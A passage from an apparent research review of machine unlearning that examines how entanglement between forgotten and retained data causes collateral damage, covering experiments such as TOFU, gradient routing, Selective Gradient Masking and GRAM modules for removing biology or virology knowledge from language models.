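On CIFAR-10, most methods did little damage at any level of entanglement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SalUn and Random-label did so badly because teaching a network a wrong answer for one image also worsens its answers for the image's neighbours in the retain set. SalUn's results on CIFAR-10 don't fit this explanation, since its accuracy on the retain set rose with entanglement. It scored badly on the high-entanglement set because it forgot too much, classifying only 40.7% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77.3% for the retrained network.

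The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence that overlap causes damage. NegGrad and SalUn each lost almost 18 points or more on the retain set between the low and high overlap levels. But NegGrad+ lost none and still did most of the required forgetting, although its accuracy on new test images fell by about three points. Network design also mattered, since fine-tuning preserved retain-set accuracy in ResNet-18, but in VGG-16 it fell from 100.0% to 87.3% and then 81.7%.

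These comparisons are not entirely fair because the researchers tuned each method separately on each forget set to get the best tug-of-war score. A method could therefore give up some retained accuracy for better forgetting at one level and make a different trade at another.

Memorization also rose with entanglement. An image's memorization score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.08 for the low-entanglement set, 0.13 for the medium set and 0.39 for the high set. Zhao and colleagues regard memorization as a separate cause of difficulty and tested it with three more forget sets, chosen by memorization score.

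Results on those sets cast doubt on whether the entanglement score predicts how hard a set is to unlearn. The least memorized images on CIFAR-10 had an entanglement score of 21,134, thirteen times that of the "high" set, yet they were easy to unlearn. SCRUB had a tug-of-war score of 0.988 on them, the same as a network that had done no unlearning. The most memorized images had a lower entanglement score, 14,737, but were much harder for most methods to unlearn.

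A random set of images also gets a very high score, because the averages of two random samples are nearly the same. For 3,000 images drawn from the 45,000 that the CIFAR-10 networks trained on, the formula gives about 12,800. All three graded sets were therefore much less entangled with the rest of the data than a random set would be. The score may be useful for comparing sets chosen in the same way, but it can't rank forget sets in general.

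Memorization was useful for choosing an unlearning method. When the researchers combined images of low, medium and high memorization in one forget set, the best method had a tug-of-war score of 0.849. The score rose to 0.965 when they handled the three groups separately, leaving the least memorized images alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized.

### From the data to the embeddings

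The entanglement score measures an intermediate step between co-occurrence and damage. It can be computed before any unlearning, which makes it useful as a warning, but it requires a trained network. By then, training has already determined what the network represents close together. Even a perfect correlation between the score and collateral damage would therefore not show whether the data determines the overlap.

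A predictor based purely on data would have to forecast the embeddings. For photographs, that means listing source variables such as shape, colour and background, finding which combinations occur, and predicting which images the network will place close together. The forecast would also have to use the class labels, because the network learns from them which differences between images matter.

Co-occurrence counts for the whole dataset would not be enough, because all three splits use the same training images and differ only in which ones are forgotten. The forgotten and kept images together cover the same range in every split, so the predictor would have to locate particular images within that range.

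These forget sets are also collections of images chosen by distance rather than capabilities, and a network can classify many of the images without having trained on them. To test a data-based predictor on capabilities, researchers could make forecasts for many different forget sets before training, then compare the forecasts first with the embeddings and finally with the damage each method causes at the same level of forgetting.

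### Invented authors at three distances

*TOFU* also groups what is kept by its distance from what is forgotten, from other fictitious authors to real authors to facts about the world. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the fictitious authors before training on them and 0.98 afterwards.

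Using gradient difference to make the model forget ten of the fictitious authors lowered its scores on the other fictitious authors as well as on those ten. The damage was smaller for material less closely related to the forgotten authors. For real authors, the damage also depended on the measure, since some of the model's answers about them got worse even though the probability it gave to the correct answer did not fall.

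The procedure drew at most one retained question for each forgotten one, or at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retained questions over the whole run. It therefore never reinforced most of the answers about the other fictitious authors, and the model may have lost some of them simply for that reason. In some runs, performance on the kept material collapsed and then partly recovered, but the signs of successful forgetting faded as it recovered.

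Counting which authors appear together would not have predicted these losses, because each question is about one author and two fictitious authors almost never share an example. But questions about different authors share a format and ask about the same kinds of fact, such as birthplace, parents and awards. In the terms of the theory, each author appears only together with that format, and the missing corner is the author without the format. A forecast would have to include shared variables like the format, which a list of topics would leave out.

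### Repairing the damage to close relatives

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* divides the retain set into "adjacent" examples, which are related to the forget set, and "remote" ones. The main experiments defined adjacency by category and didn't compute a correlation, although the paper discusses correlation. The CIFAR-100 network had to sort images into 20 broad groups of five classes each. When the forget set was aquarium fish, the other four classes in the fish group were adjacent, and the remaining 95 classes were remote.

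The table shows percentage accuracy on the training images. DELETE is a recent method that trains the network partly to copy the original network's outputs.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5 | 72.8 | 91.3 |
| SSD | 37.4 | 43.8 | 76.0 |
| SCRUB | 4.5 | 58.7 | 82.7 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 52.3 | 86.4 |
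| DELETE | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 |
| Two-stage method | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Under the older methods, accuracy fell more on the other fish than on the remote classes. Shared units may be part of the reason, but so is the shared label. To get aquarium fish wrong, the network has to stop labeling them "fish". The easiest way to do that, and almost exactly what seems to have happened under DELETE, is to stop labeling anything "fish".

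The two-stage method initially does the same. Its first stage raises the loss on aquarium fish and holds the loss on remote classes steady, without protecting the other fish. This stage reduced accuracy on the other fish to 0.1%, according to the paper's text (the row labels in its table seem to be swapped). The second stage trains the network on the other fish again. Before each step, it removes any part of the update that would, to a first approximation, change the average loss on the forget set or the remote classes.

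Holding the average loss on the forgotten images steady was not enough to keep them forgotten, and accuracy on aquarium fish rose back to 18.9%. Two images with losses of 0.1 and 9.9 have the same average as two with losses of 5 and 5, but the network still remembers the image with a loss of 0.1. The researchers therefore sorted the losses on the forgotten images from lowest to highest and penalised changes at each position in the list. With this penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish stayed at zero and accuracy on the other fish recovered to 98.2%. On new images of the other fish, accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.0% before unlearning.

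So collateral damage can be almost total and still be reversible. A forecast based on shared categories would have identified the other fish as most at risk, but it could not have predicted how much accuracy the network would finally lose on them. The outcome also varied between networks. SCRUB cut accuracy on the other fish to 58.7% in a ResNet, but in a vision transformer it left that accuracy at almost 100% while reducing accuracy on aquarium fish to 1.9%.

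The repair requires knowing which examples are adjacent, and a forecast could help identify them. It wouldn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers wrongly labelled a fifth of the adjacent images as remote, accuracy on the other fish was still 93.9% on training images and 77.3% on new ones. They also identified adjacent images from the network's embeddings, by counting how often each kept image was among the 20 nearest neighbours of a forgotten one, and reported similar overall performance.

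Forgetting in these experiments requires more than removing the influence of data. A network retrained without aquarium fish still recognised 38.4% of them as fish, presumably because it had learned what fish look like from the other four classes of fish. In a similar test on Tiny-ImageNet, a network retrained without dogs correctly classified 62.8% of them as mammals. Reducing these figures to zero means making the network misclassify images that it could classify correctly from what it keeps. A developer who removes hazardous biology faces the same problem if the model can infer some of it from ordinary biology.

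The repair worked less well when the two sets were very similar. In a test on celebrity photographs, the forgotten faces differed from the adjacent ones only in age or in whether the person wore glasses. On new images, the two-stage method lowered accuracy on the forgotten group from 81.4% to 25.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on the adjacent group from 89.9% to 75.1%.

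## Training biology and virology into removable parts of a model

When developers repair a network after removal, as in the aquarium fish experiment, they have to work with whatever sharing ordinary training produced. They can also control the sharing during training by letting biology text change only a part of the network that they can delete later.

So far, this works well when the kept text is far from the removed subject and less well when the two are neighbours.

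### Gradient routing and absorption

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training program calculates the gradient. The gradient gives how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) changed only the backward pass, multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is zero, the gradient stops, so the user can choose which examples change which parts of the network.

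In one test, the researchers trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could shape only the first half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the second. A new decoder trained on the second half could reproduce 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same output for every image of 0 to 4. Ordinary training does not separate the digits like this. Even an autoencoder trained on only one group can reproduce the other accurately, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes. To help the two halves specialise, the researchers also penalised the code's total activity, much like the penalty in the efficiency theory.

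The method also affects unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Routed examples create features in the reserved part of the network that also help to predict related text. This leaves less error on that text for the rest of the network to learn from, so the knowledge collects in the reserved part. This effect, called absorption, is useful when labels are incomplete, but the reserved part can also absorb knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

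An early attempt to remove virology from a model harmed its performance on ordinary text even more than on biology. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. The words included "virus" and "vaccine", but also "DNA", "gene" and "cell". Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text. After a little retraining on web text and then on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology papers but only 0.03 higher on web text. This gap suggests that the method partly separated virology from general knowledge, but the model also had much more varied web text than biology text to relearn from.

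### How Selective Gradient Masking works

The rest of that model always trained with the reserved units switched on, so it could come to depend on them. *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which avoids this by switching the reserved units off for some of the training. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to vary entanglement.

In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer, along with the weights attached to them. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of the attention mechanism. All the other weights were to be kept. Training then handled three groups of articles differently:

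1. For articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction. The program calculates the full gradient, then sets it to zero for the weights to be kept, so only the reserved weights change.
2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program sets the reserved weights to zero before the prediction. The rest of the network therefore learns to work without them.
3. For the remaining articles, training is ordinary and any weight can change.

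When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient as it passed back through the activations, which also distorted the updates to earlier weights. Their method also let the examples to be forgotten change some weights that the developer would keep. SGTM calculates the complete gradient before discarding the unwanted parts.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After ablation, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount, so the unlabelled Spanish had mostly trained the reserved weights even though it was not restricted to them. The leakage into the other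 weights was smaller in larger models, at least between 8 and 64 million parameters. However, biology and medicine are much harder to tell apart than two languages.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main experiment used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A classifier assigned each article its most likely topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The comparison included the weak filter, which removed only those articles, and the strict filter, which also removed the adjacent subjects. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

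The table shows compute penalties. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes to see how the loss falls with compute, then worked out how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each result. A penalty of 95% means it would need only 5% of the full amount, and a negative penalty means it would need more than the full amount.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
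|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The difference between the two filters gives a rough measure of how much biology a model learns from adjacent articles. A model's knowledge of biology was worth 5% of the full compute with those articles and 4% without them. Most of what these models know about biology therefore comes from articles labelled as biology. The one-point gap is still a proportional increase of about a quarter. Both figures are rounded, so the true increase could be anything from almost zero to more than half.

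The weak filter also shows how much harm comes from missing data alone. Leaving out biology articles made the model 7% worse on adjacent subjects, even though it was trained on slightly more articles on those subjects than the ordinary model was. No units were deleted, so deleting shared units can't explain the drop.

SGTM's penalty on adjacent subjects was 38%. Like the weak filter, it trained on the adjacent articles and prevented labelled biology articles from changing the weights that stayed in the final model. Missing data should therefore account for about 7%, the same as the weak filter's penalty. SGTM is also less efficient in general, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because it was 15 points worse than the weak filter on general subjects and 31 points worse on adjacent ones.

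Absorption probably explains much of the extra damage. If the reserved units help predict an unlabelled article on medicine, the other weights learn less from it, so ablating the reserved units removes some medical knowledge along with the biology.

*Beyond Data Filtering* presents the result more favourably. At points in training where the models had the same loss on adjacent articles, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. This is the right comparison for a developer who wants to remove as much biology as possible for a given amount of damage to adjacent knowledge. That damage was still substantial, though on general articles the penalty was low, at about 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures).

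Repeating the experiment with military and warfare articles gave a similar pattern, with history, biography and transportation as the related subjects.

### The price of keeping biology separate

SGTM also prevented the model from learning much biology. The penalty on biology was already 85% before ablation. Training on biology articles could improve only the reserved units, which were a small part of the network.

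Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a looser version. They reserved 256 MLP units in each layer and let biology articles also update the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the weights that carry the MLP units' output back to the residual stream. Sharing more weights helped the model learn biology, reducing the penalty before ablation to 30%, but it also made biology harder to remove. The penalty after ablation was only 88%, compared with 99% for the strict version.

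This is expected if biology relies on skills that the rest of Wikipedia also requires. It doesn't show that biology must share individual units with other subjects, because the looser version changed several things at once and also quadrupled the number of reserved MLP units.

### GRAM and the compute ratio

A developer might want to remove virology for most users but keep it for a vaccine laboratory. With filtering, each version of the model needs its own training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for getting all the versions from one run.

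GRAM adds a small module of extra MLP units for each specialist subject to every layer. The output of a layer's MLP part is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*ᵢₙ) + …,

where *h*ᵢₙ is the list of numbers entering it, *E*₁ is the main MLP, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. With four modules there are sixteen possible settings.

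On a batch of virology text, the main MLP and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module on this batch, but it updates the shared weights, which include the main MLP, attention and embeddings, only some of the time (with a probability of one half in the largest experiments). On a batch of general text, training always updates the shared weights, and with a probability of one fifth it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module. This trains the shared weights to work both with and without modules.

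An experiment on children's stories shows why the second rule matters. When a module was on for every general batch, the shared weights never trained alone, and performance on general text fell sharply after all the modules were deleted. More moderate settings avoided this. This failure resembles a missing corner, since the network was never trained on general text without a module, but the gap came from the training procedure, not the text.

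To compare results across subjects, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. Suppose that a baseline model, trained normally on all the data, ends with a loss of 2.9 on virology after 10,000 steps, having reached 3.0 at step 6,000. A model that finishes with a loss of 3.0 has a compute ratio of 0.6. In general,

compute ratio = *s*(loss of the model) / *s*(final loss of the baseline),

where *s*(ℓ) is the step at which the baseline reached loss ℓ. To calculate it, the researchers fit the curve *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α) to the baseline's loss on each subject and read the curve backwards. The ratio can exceed 1 if a model does better than the baseline.

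Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. A compute ratio of 0.78 therefore does not mean that a model has 78% of a capability. If loss fell in proportion to *s*^(−0.1), for example, a ratio of 0.78 would mean a loss only 2.5% higher than the baseline's, and a ratio of 0.05 would mean a loss 35% higher.

### How much the shared weights learn

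Roland and colleagues also used the children's stories to vary how often specialist text updates the shared weights. They treated four of 48 story topics as specialist subjects and trained small models of about 26 million parameters. The table shows compute ratios.

| Training method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, shared weights never learn from specialist topics | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
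| GRAM, shared weights always learn from specialist topics | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting the shared weights learn from every story improved performance on everything, including the topics the researchers later tried to remove. Deleting a module then left a compute ratio of 0.89, about halfway between the filtered model and the baseline, which has a ratio of 1. So much of the knowledge went into the shared weights, even though every specialist topic had its own module. Because this is the GRAM setting closest to ordinary training, the result suggests that ordinary training would not keep the topics separate.

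An earlier design called DEMix goes to the opposite extreme, giving each subject its own MLP with no main MLP shared by all of them. On the same stories, it used compute inefficiently, with a compute ratio of only 0.25 for general stories and 0.18 for kept topics. Roland and colleagues attribute this to each MLP having to learn basic language from scratch, using the small amount of text in its specialist topic. Some sharing is therefore very useful, at least when a subject has little text of its own.

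### Virology and three other specialist subjects

The more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. General text came to about 16 billion tokens, of which 83% was educational web text and most of the rest was computer code. The four specialist subjects had about 40 million tokens each:

- virology papers from Europe PMC, a library of biomedical research,
- cybersecurity papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers,
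- nuclear physics papers from arXiv and the US Department of Energy,
- code in Lisp, a programming language that the researchers removed from the general code.

Each module was a tenth as wide as the main MLP. To help the modules learn, GRAM sampled their text three or four times as often as the baseline did, and used less general text to keep total compute equal.

GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on subjects that were kept and on subjects that were removed. Virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98 when its module was on. As the researchers turned up any one of the four modules from zero to full strength, the ratio for its subject rose to about 1 while the ratio for general text stayed about the same. When retrained on a removed subject, GRAM models relearned it about as slowly as models that had never seen its data, and much more slowly than models that had unlearned it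 after training.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights, did about as well. The researchers trained a base model on general text, froze it, and then trained the adapters on specialist text. Removing an adapter could not reduce the base model's general ability, because the base model had never depended on it. This simpler method shows that training on specialist text after general text can also keep subjects apart. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, while GRAM's modules combined well.

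When half the text had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general text. In models with 400 million parameters, the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two methods. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. Absorption is the likely reason GRAM did better, though Roland and colleagues say they have not tested this directly.

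Real labels are likely to be worse than labels that are correct but only half complete. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a hazardous-biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which caught 98% of the hazardous text but removed more than 8% of the training data. Only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A filter like this can damage a model's knowledge of related subjects by removing their text, even if the network would have stored them in separate units.

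### What a model learns from the remaining data

Filtering also shows how much a model can learn about a subject without training on text about it. The next table gives the share of the ordinary training compute that an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model.

| Text left out | Tested on | Share of ordinary compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | Biology | 0.05 |
| Biology and adjacent articles | Biology | 0.04 |
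| Biology and adjacent articles | Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.33 |
| Selected topics in children's stories | The missing topics | 0.78 |

The ranking is plausible because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other children's stories, but can't learn the details of biology from articles on history. The rest of Wikipedia seems more useful for medicine, chemistry and the environment than for biology, perhaps partly because articles on geography also describe the environment.

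The specialist subjects in the GRAM experiments are in between. In a LoRA model with 200 million parameters, the subjects whose adapters were off had an average ratio of about 0.61. The frozen base model had never trained on specialist text, so this ratio roughly measures the effect of filtering.

These results don't show that general text contains twelve times as much virology or nuclear physics as biology. The Wikipedia penalties come from models of different sizes, while the compute ratio comes from successive stages of one training run. More importantly, biology was 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, but each specialist subject was only about 0.25% of the GRAM text. The less a baseline learns from a subject's own text, the closer a filtered model will come to matching it. The web text probably also contained plenty about viruses and computer security.

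Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. General performance remained near the baseline, while the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more of what is specific to each subject.

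If that is right, experiments on small models will tend to overstate how much of a removed subject survives. However, Roland and colleagues point out in their blog post about the work that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio fell because these models were further behind an even better baseline.

These scaling results are weaker evidence about virology than the blog post implies. The post says virology was the subject removed, but according to the paper, the comparison kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The researchers also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology was unusually high, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches.

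### Separated subjects and the forecast from data

SGTM and GRAM are further evidence that forecasts based on co-occurrence can apply only to ordinary training. This is because a routed model can store subjects differently from an ordinary model trained on the same text.

This doesn't contradict Dorrell and colleagues' theorem, which identifies the code that uses the least energy when nothing restricts how a network learns. Routing restricts learning by blocking some of the updates. If mixed units would save energy, forcing subjects apart should make learning less efficient, and SGTM does have this effect. But the effect can't confirm the theorem. Biology articles can't improve most of an SGTM network's weights, so the network would probably learn less efficiently even if separate units used the least energy.

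Separation was also easier in these experiments than it would be in ordinary text, because the data was already divided by subject. In GRAM, the labels came from the source of the text, so a virology module could learn the style of biomedical papers as well as virology. Roland and colleagues tried to limit this by including general arXiv papers in the general text and converting them in the same way. This is a good control for cybersecurity, which also came from arXiv, but a weaker one for virology, which came from a different library.

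A bigger gap is that GRAM's low collateral damage was measured only on general text. A model could lose a lot of molecular biology without much effect on an average dominated by web pages and code, just as the loss of virology barely changed the average MMLU score in the WMDP experiments. Shilov and colleagues did test SGTM on neighbouring subjects, and it did far more damage there. To check the forecast for virology and molecular biology, researchers could switch off GRAM's virology module, test the model on molecular biology passages that do and don't mention viruses, and compare the results with those of a model that never saw the virology papers.

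Roland and colleagues measured which words in one example sentence, about a dormant herpes virus, became harder to predict when they removed virology from the model. These were mainly technical words, including "latency", "viral" and "expression". "Expression" is a standard term in molecular biology, so this could be the kind of damage that the worked example predicts in the overlap between the two fields. But the researchers chose the sentence to illustrate the effect, and filtering the training data also affected technical words, so the cause could be missing data rather than shared units.

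Better routing may not solve the problem for subjects this close. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM work, acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Cloud and colleagues likewise expect routing to improve the trade-off between removal and damage without eliminating it. If making a vaccine and making a weapon require the same knowledge, a developer can choose where the network stores it but can't remove it for one use and keep it for the other.

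When two subjects do not need the same knowledge, separating them in training may make later unlearning safer. *Learn to be Unlearned* describes a method that groups the training data by meaning, without human labels, and routes each group mainly to its own block of parameters. To forget an example, it applies an existing unlearning method only to the block for that example's group. On TOFU and another unlearning benchmark, this preserved more of the model's other abilities than existing methods did, while forgetting a similar amount. The benefit could come from the groups sharing fewer parameters, from confining the unlearning to one block, or from both.

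## Six models with the same data and different degrees of entanglement

To test whether sharing causes collateral damage, researchers need models that learned from the same text but share to different degrees. Wybitul and colleagues trained six such models for a paper published in September 2026. The models that separated biology from other subjects most clearly lost the least general knowledge when made to unlearn biology. This is the best evidence so far for the second claim, but it also casts doubt on the first.

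### One body of text and six training runs

All six models have 254 million parameters in 16 layers and learned from the same English Wikipedia text. Wybitul and colleagues varied how often they applied SGTM, which lets labelled biology articles change only a reserved part of the network. They applied it in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. With no SGTM, the 0% model is an ordinary language model.

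A developer would normally finish SGTM by deleting the reserved part. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place, so the six models have the same architecture and differ only in their training. They then tried to use methods meant for ordinary models to make each model forget biology.

Biology made up about 3.7% of the tokens. The rest of the text served as the retain domain, apart from a group of subjects close to biology, which the researchers tested separately. The forget set was the same for every model, whereas the image experiments in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* varied the forget set and kept the network fixed.

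### Measuring the separation

To check that entanglement varied across the models as intended, Wybitul and colleagues compared how each model represents biology text and text from the retain domain. They averaged final-layer activations to turn each piece of text into a point, then used three measures to compare the cloud of biology points with the cloud of retain-domain points.

The first is the entanglement score from the image experiments, which Wybitul and colleagues call the variance entanglement score. It divides the scatter within the clouds by the distance between their averages.

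The second is maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a similarity function *k* that is large for two nearby points and close to zero for two distant ones. With *b* and *b*′ standing for biology points and *r* and *r*′ for retained points,

MMD² = average *k*(*b*, *b*′) + average *k*(*r*, *r*′) − 2 × average *k*(*b*, *r*).

If the two clouds have the same distribution, the terms cancel. If the clouds are far apart, the last term almost vanishes and the result is large.

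The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto a random line and measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move along it to match the other. It averages the squared distances, then averages the results over 512 random lines.

| Measure | Direction for more separated subjects |
|---|---|
| Variance entanglement score | Lower |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Higher |
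| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Higher |

The second and third measures guard against the first one's dependence on averages, because they also register differences in how the points are spread.

Separation jumped as the time SGTM was on rose from 40% to 60%, so the six models fall into two groups of three, with smaller differences within each group.

As a control, the researchers also compared the retain domain with the adjacent subjects. SGTM treats those two kinds of text alike, so a general spreading-out of all subjects should appear in this comparison too, but a change specific to biology should not.

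### The cost of forgetting biology

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology while training on retained text. It gives less weight to words that the model already finds unlikely, which keeps the method from spending all its effort on words the model has forgotten.
- WDR trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
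- RMU, the method from the WMDP experiments, disrupts the activations for biology text.

They ran WGA and WDR at six settings each and RMU at four, with five random seeds per setting, for a total of 480 unlearning runs across six models. For each model and method, they then drew a frontier showing the smallest increase in retain loss for each increase in biology loss.

They compared the frontiers at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4. There, the model assigns the correct next word in biology text about two thirds of its former probability, as a geometric average over words. The retain cost is the rise in loss on retained text at that point.

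| Method | Retain cost of the most entangled model, relative to the most disentangled | Order of the six models | Cost for adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | As predicted, in two clusters | Same order, with a gap of about 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | As predicted, except for the 20% model | No clear order |
| WDR | 1.3 times | As predicted, but the errors overlap | Same order, but the errors overlap |

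The WDR result is stronger than its overlapping error ranges suggest. The average damage to adjacent subjects followed the predicted order across all six models, which would happen by chance only once in 720 tries. But each degree of SGTM has only one trained model, and the five seeds repeat only the unlearning, so a lucky or unlucky training run would affect every result for that model.

Adjacent subjects matter most for a case like virology and molecular biology, but the evidence on them is weaker. No method trained on adjacent text, either to protect it or to damage it. Under WGA, a more separated model kept its adjacent knowledge much better. Under RMU, the frontiers largely overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues note that RMU did by far the least damage of the three methods, and they think the differences were too small to detect. That explanation is reasonable, but only one method gave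 a clear result for adjacent subjects.

### What else SGTM changed

Wybitul and colleagues conclude that entanglement is one of the causes of collateral damage. Differences in the data or the unlearning method can't explain their results, but other differences between the models might, because SGTM changes more than how far apart two subjects are.

The separated models may be worse at biology even before unlearning. The default form of SGTM in *Beyond Data Filtering* had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before ablation. Suppose that an ordinary model has a biology loss of 3.0 and that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1. The SGTM model would then start at a loss of about 3.63, which is higher than the 3.4 the ordinary model would reach after unlearning.

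These losses are invented, but they show why Wybitul and colleagues were right to compare increases in loss. If the models were compared at a fixed final loss of 3.4 instead, the separated model would need no unlearning and so would seem to have no collateral damage.

Even so, raising the loss by 0.4 may be easier from a worse starting point. Under plain gradient ascent, the push on the score of a correct word is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word, so the push is stronger for words the model already predicts badly. WGA multiplies this push by *p*^α. Wybitul and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a word with a probability of 0.1 still gets about one and a half times the push of a word with a probability of 0.5. Adding an ordinary model that had seen fewer biology articles, so that it started with the same biology loss as a separated model, would help test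 this.

This could account for some of the fourfold gap, but I doubt it accounts for all of it, particularly since RMU doesn't work by raising the loss on words.

The jump between 40% and 60% offers a better check. Under WGA, costs split into two clusters there, just as the measured separation did. They should have fallen in fairly even steps if they simply followed the amount of SGTM, so they seem to depend on something that changed abruptly. Entanglement is the obvious candidate, but the models might also have begun to store most of their biology knowledge in the reserved weights at that point.

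### Separate subjects or a convenient location

SGTM separates biology from other subjects and also puts it in a small part of the network. An unlearning method might do less damage because it has fewer weights to change, even if those weights still have other uses.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of where information is stored in models with one billion and seven billion parameters. They took 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset, with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and divided them into six groups. Training on text about each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers therefore knew which weights to target to make the models forget three of the groups and keep the other three.

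When the researchers restricted gradient difference to the weights that held the forgotten groups, it removed the targeted details, mostly preserved the others, and was usually at least as hard to reverse as the other methods. Ordinary methods barely targeted those weights. The researchers measured precision as the probability that a weight from the right set would rank above one from outside it, based on how unlearning had changed them, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise ordinary method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it removed them almost as well as the restricted method.

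This suggests that methods like those in the six-model experiment wouldn't automatically benefit from a capability being stored in a convenient location. But the comparison is loose, because *LACUNA* scattered its chosen weights at random while SGTM reserves whole units and attention heads. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, so gradient ascent on a strongly separated model might also mainly change the right weights without being directed to them.

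*LACUNA* also shows that storing knowledge in separate weights doesn't guarantee selective forgetting. One method in the paper, AlphaEdit, selects layers that seem to hold facts and edits them. At more aggressive settings, it lowered performance almost equally on questions about the people the model was meant to forget and those it was meant to remember. The two groups' details were in different weights, but the questions about them had similar structures, and the model presumably used much of the same computation to answer them.

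### Averages, units and small models

Like the entanglement score, the other two measures give no information about single units, because rotating the activations changes them little or not at all. The experiment can therefore show that models with more separate representations are damaged less, but not that mixed units cause the damage.

For unlearning by gradient ascent, separate representations may be what counts. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses a simple case, linear regression, in which the model predicts **w**·**x** for an input **x**. Let **x**_f be the input to forget and *e* the model's error on it. One step of gradient ascent with step size η adds η*e***x**_f to the weights, so the prediction for any other input **x** changes by

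η*e*(**x**_f·**x**).

Forgetting one input does no damage to inputs at right angles to it and a lot of damage to inputs that point the same way. Rotating all the inputs and weights together leaves the product **x**_f·**x** unchanged, so the damage is the same whether the individual units are modular or mixed.

Two recent studies of larger networks find the same pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, language models gave worse answers on retained examples whose representations were closer to those of the forget set. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tested erasing concepts from image generators, using a score where lower means more damage. Under one method, the score was 31.96 for "castle", which had an entanglement of 0.27, and 1.81 for "dog", which had an entanglement of 0.89. Neither study controlled the degree of entanglement, so the more entangled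 material could also differ in other ways, such as how closely related its content is. The six-model experiment avoids this problem by using the same forget and retain domains for every model.

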